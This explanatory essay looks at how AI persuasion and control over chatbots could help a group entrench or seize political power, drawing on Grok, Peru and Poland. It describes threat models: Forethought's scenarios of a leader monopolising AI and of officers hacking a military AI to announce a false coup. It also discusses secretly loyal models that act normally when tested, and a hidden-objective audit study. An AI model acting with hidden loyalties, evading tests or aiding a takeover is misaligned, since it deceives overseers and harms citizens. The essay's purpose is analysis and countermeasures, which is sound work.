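Suppliers can quickly change a chatbot's political answers. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, started bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, and it began publishing those instructions.

One edit reached every user of Grok on X at once, which no campaign could have done. But users noticed within hours, because the replies had nothing to do with their questions. A supplier that made slight changes only to its chatbot's answers about tax or immigration might go unnoticed, because each user would see one plausible answer and have nothing to compare it with.

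An AI supplier's effect on an election might still be small. About 3% of American adults told Pew that they wanted voting suggestions from chatbots in 2026. If, to use invented numbers, one supplier served half of those people and its assistant's slant changed one in ten of their votes, it would change the votes of about 0.15% of adults, enough to matter only in a very close race. The supplier would have more influence if people came to rely on its assistant for news, work and personal advice all year.

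Competition limits this power if people are willing to switch assistants. Opening another chatbot takes a minute and requires no new skill. Switching becomes harder once an assistant remembers years of conversations or an employer has built its software around it. Users who like an assistant's slant also have no reason to leave over it. An openly partisan assistant would probably lose the users who disagreed with it first and keep an audience that already agreed.

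Users can't easily protect themselves by judging the answers either, since participants in the 2026 British experiments could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of AI persuasion will depend less on its audience than on the people who build and deploy it. They don't assume the result will be bad. Some of the models they tested were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and much ordinary political advocacy is also misleading. A supplier that cared about accuracy could leave its users better informed than political campaigns do.

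### Winning office and changing the rules

A party can use a temporary edge in persuasion to win an election, then use the powers of office to make later elections easier to win. It might change the voting rules, take over the broadcasters or decide who may use the most capable AI.

In Peru in the 1990s, for example, President Alberto Fujimori's intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, bribed opposition politicians, judges and media owners while elections and courts continued to operate. He kept receipts and filmed many of his meetings with them, partly so that he could threaten anyone who turned against him. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to compare what he paid for each kind of help.

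| Who received the money | Usual monthly bribe | Total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000 |
| Large television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | Over $3 million |

Montesinos clearly spent far more on television than on parliament and the courts together, although the total for judges is partly a guess because their records are incomplete. For $500,000 a month, Channel 2 agreed to let him review its news before broadcast and to show nothing about candidates without his written approval.

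McMillan and Zoido think television cost Montesinos so much partly because he needed every channel with a large audience. A single popular channel that refused his bribes could tell the whole country what the others were hiding, so each owner could demand a high price. Opposition members of Congress had less bargaining power. Fujimori's party had 51 of the 120 seats after the 2000 election, so it needed only ten more votes for a majority. Montesinos could choose those ten from 69 opposition members, and if one asked for too much he could approach another. He bought 17, five of whom stayed in their own parties as informants.

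Television also let citizens act together. Someone who learns that the government is breaking the law may not protest alone, but may join in if they expect many others to protest. When a channel broadcasts the evidence, viewers see it and know that many others have seen it too.

On this account, the judges were useful to Montesinos only if he also controlled television. One way they helped was on the elections board, where compliant judges allowed Fujimori to run for a third term despite the constitutional limit.

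The bribes reflect Montesinos's own judgment, and he misjudged at least one channel. He did not bribe Channel N, a small cable station with tens of thousands of viewers, whose owners may have been unwilling to take a bribe. On 14 September 2000, an opposition congressman released a video of Montesinos bribing a politician, and Channel N showed it repeatedly. The larger channels then aired it too, despite Montesinos's threats, and the government soon collapsed. Fujimori had won his third term less than four months before the video's release.

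A government that wanted to control what AI assistants tell people would face the same difficulty if many suppliers had large audiences. One honest assistant could answer the questions that the others avoided. But chatbots are a poor replacement for Channel N, because they answer people in private. A million users could each learn about a bribe without knowing that anyone else had asked. They would still need broadcasters or social media to make the scandal public and help them act together.

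Peru is also an imperfect model for an early adopter, because Montesinos already controlled the intelligence service's secret budget when he bought the channels. His case explains how people in office can extend their control, but is little help in understanding how persuasion could get them there.

More recently, Poland's Law and Justice party won the 2015 election and quickly passed a law that let a minister choose the heads of public television and radio. The public broadcaster then strongly favoured the party. A state-controlled oil company later bought a large group of regional newspapers.

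In 2021, Poland's parliament also passed a bill that would have forced the American owner of TVN, a private broadcaster critical of the government, to give up control. Peru had used a similar method against Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2. After the channel investigated Montesinos, the government took away Ivcher's citizenship, and with it his right to own a television station. Poland's president vetoed the TVN bill. Law and Justice lost its majority in 2023, after eight years in power.

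Poland's new government replaced the heads of public television within days of taking office, though critics disputed whether this was legal. The previous Polish government had controlled the public broadcaster, and a government in Peru had controlled nearly every large channel, but neither stayed in power permanently. Both still held office for years, and much of what they did in that time was hard to undo.

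Rules on AI could also give a governing party an advantage in persuasion. A government might allow only licensed companies to offer political advice, then license those that favour it. It could restrict the strongest models for security reasons while its own officials continued to use them. The opposition would then fall behind even if the technology spread quickly elsewhere. But a governing party has some reason not to create these powers, because its opponents would inherit them if it lost the next election.

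### Seizing power

In the most extreme case, a small group could use AI to take over the state. A Forethought report lists persuasion among the abilities that could help, along with weapons development, political strategy and hacking. The report assumes AI far more capable than today's, so its scenarios are arguments about what could happen.

In one scenario, a head of state puts all advanced AI development under a new government agency and keeps the best systems for himself. These systems help his party win elections by landslides. He then uses AI to watch the public and find grounds to prosecute his opponents. He secretly orders a cyberattack, blames it on a foreign power, and uses it to justify claiming emergency powers. By the time he dissolves the legislature, few people are able or willing to stop him.

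In this scenario, persuasion wins the elections and weakens resistance, but much of the rest depends on hacking and surveillance. Little evidence so far supports the assumption that well-designed messages could produce landslides. In experiments, tailoring messages to each person has hardly made them more persuasive, and most of any effect disappeared within months. A president with exclusive access to a much better system might achieve more, but no experiment has tested such a system.

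Another of Forethought's scenarios needs much less persuasion. Most of a country's military staff rely on the same AI system for advice, and a few officers hack it. The system then tells everyone that the armed forces support a coup and that it has already succeeded. Coups often work by making success seem inevitable, because soldiers who expect a coup to succeed have little reason to risk their lives opposing it. People would have to believe the false message for only a few hours, so it would not matter that the effects of persuasion slowly fade.

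Persuasion may matter less once a leader can replace people with AI. Even dictators have always needed soldiers and officials to obey them, but Forethought argues that future AI systems could do those jobs while remaining loyal to one person. The leader would then no longer have to persuade people who could once have stopped him by refusing to obey. He might also depend less on the public for money if taxes on AI companies replaced taxes on workers.

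Some writers think this kind of control could last far longer than any past regime. Holden Karnofsky uses the idea in his argument that this could be the most important century in history. But in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls his account of it "pretty hand-wavy" and says it rests partly on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel.

Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman make a fuller case in *AGI and Lock-in*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can do. Human institutions change partly because their leaders die and successors interpret the rules differently. An institution run by AGI could keep exact digital copies of its founding values and of the systems that first interpreted them. If a later system began to drift, the institution could compare it with the originals and correct it.

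Finnveden and his co-authors conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years or more, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create it and gave it the means to defend itself. That condition would be very hard to meet. Their argument concerns how long control could last once somebody had it, and an advantage in persuasion would be only a small part of gaining it. They also assume that engineers can make AI systems reliably pursue a chosen set of values. Otherwise, the institution might drift from its founders' aims or escape their control.

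### Which countermeasures fit which danger

Wide access to AI is the most direct way to counter an early adopter's lead over its rivals. Where public release would be too risky, Forethought wants developers to at least give auditors, the executive and the legislature access to AI's general intellectual and strategic abilities. This could prevent a president from having a much better AI political adviser than the legislature that has to check the president's decisions.

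But wide access does little to limit the influence of the company that supplies the model everyone uses. Users need alternative assistants, preferably from companies with different owners. Arthur's model suggests that governments would find it hard to choose the right subsidy for a struggling competitor. Once increasing returns have put one product well ahead, a small subsidy will not revive its rival, while a large one may drive out the leader and create a new monopoly.

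Governments may find it easier to help users switch suppliers, for example by requiring suppliers to let users take their conversation history with them. They can also avoid depending on one company. Forethought advises armed forces to use AI from several independent developers, so that one compromised system cannot mislead everybody. Parliaments, courts and newspapers could do the same with the AI assistants that draft their briefings.

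Disclosure helps when it tells people something they can use. Labels that say only that AI wrote a message don't seem to reduce its effect. If a supplier publishes its chatbot's instructions, journalists can check whether the instructions favour a party and notice when they change. Published instructions don't reveal a slant that comes from training, but outsiders could look for one by asking an assistant the same questions about rival candidates every week and publishing the differences in its answers.

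A secret loyalty would be harder to find, because the system might behave normally whenever it recognised a test. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. Three teams succeeded, all of which could also examine the model's parameters and training data, while the team that could only talk with the model failed.

Forethought similarly wants auditors to see training data, the code that produced it and the model's internal workings. Companies may refuse to share so much with outsiders. An auditor may also fail if the developer's AI is much more capable than the auditor's tools.

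Developers could train their models to refuse to help with a coup, but political persuasion is harder to restrict. Lobbying and campaigning are legal, and a request for help with a speech looks the same whoever makes it. Forethought suggests that developers review usage records over time, since a pattern may be visible only across many conversations. These reviews would also give developers detailed knowledge of their customers' political plans, so somebody independent would have to oversee the reviewers.

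Forethought proposes a rule that state AI systems must not serve partisan interests, to keep a government from using its office to entrench itself. A president who controls the agency enforcing the rule might ignore it. The rule would be harder to evade if suppliers wrote it into their contracts and trained their models to follow it, because the president could not then change it alone.

Such rules may also be easier to agree on early. Forethought argues that powerful people have good reason to accept limits while none of them knows who will be able to seize power. Once one party or company has a clear lead, it has much more to lose by agreeing.
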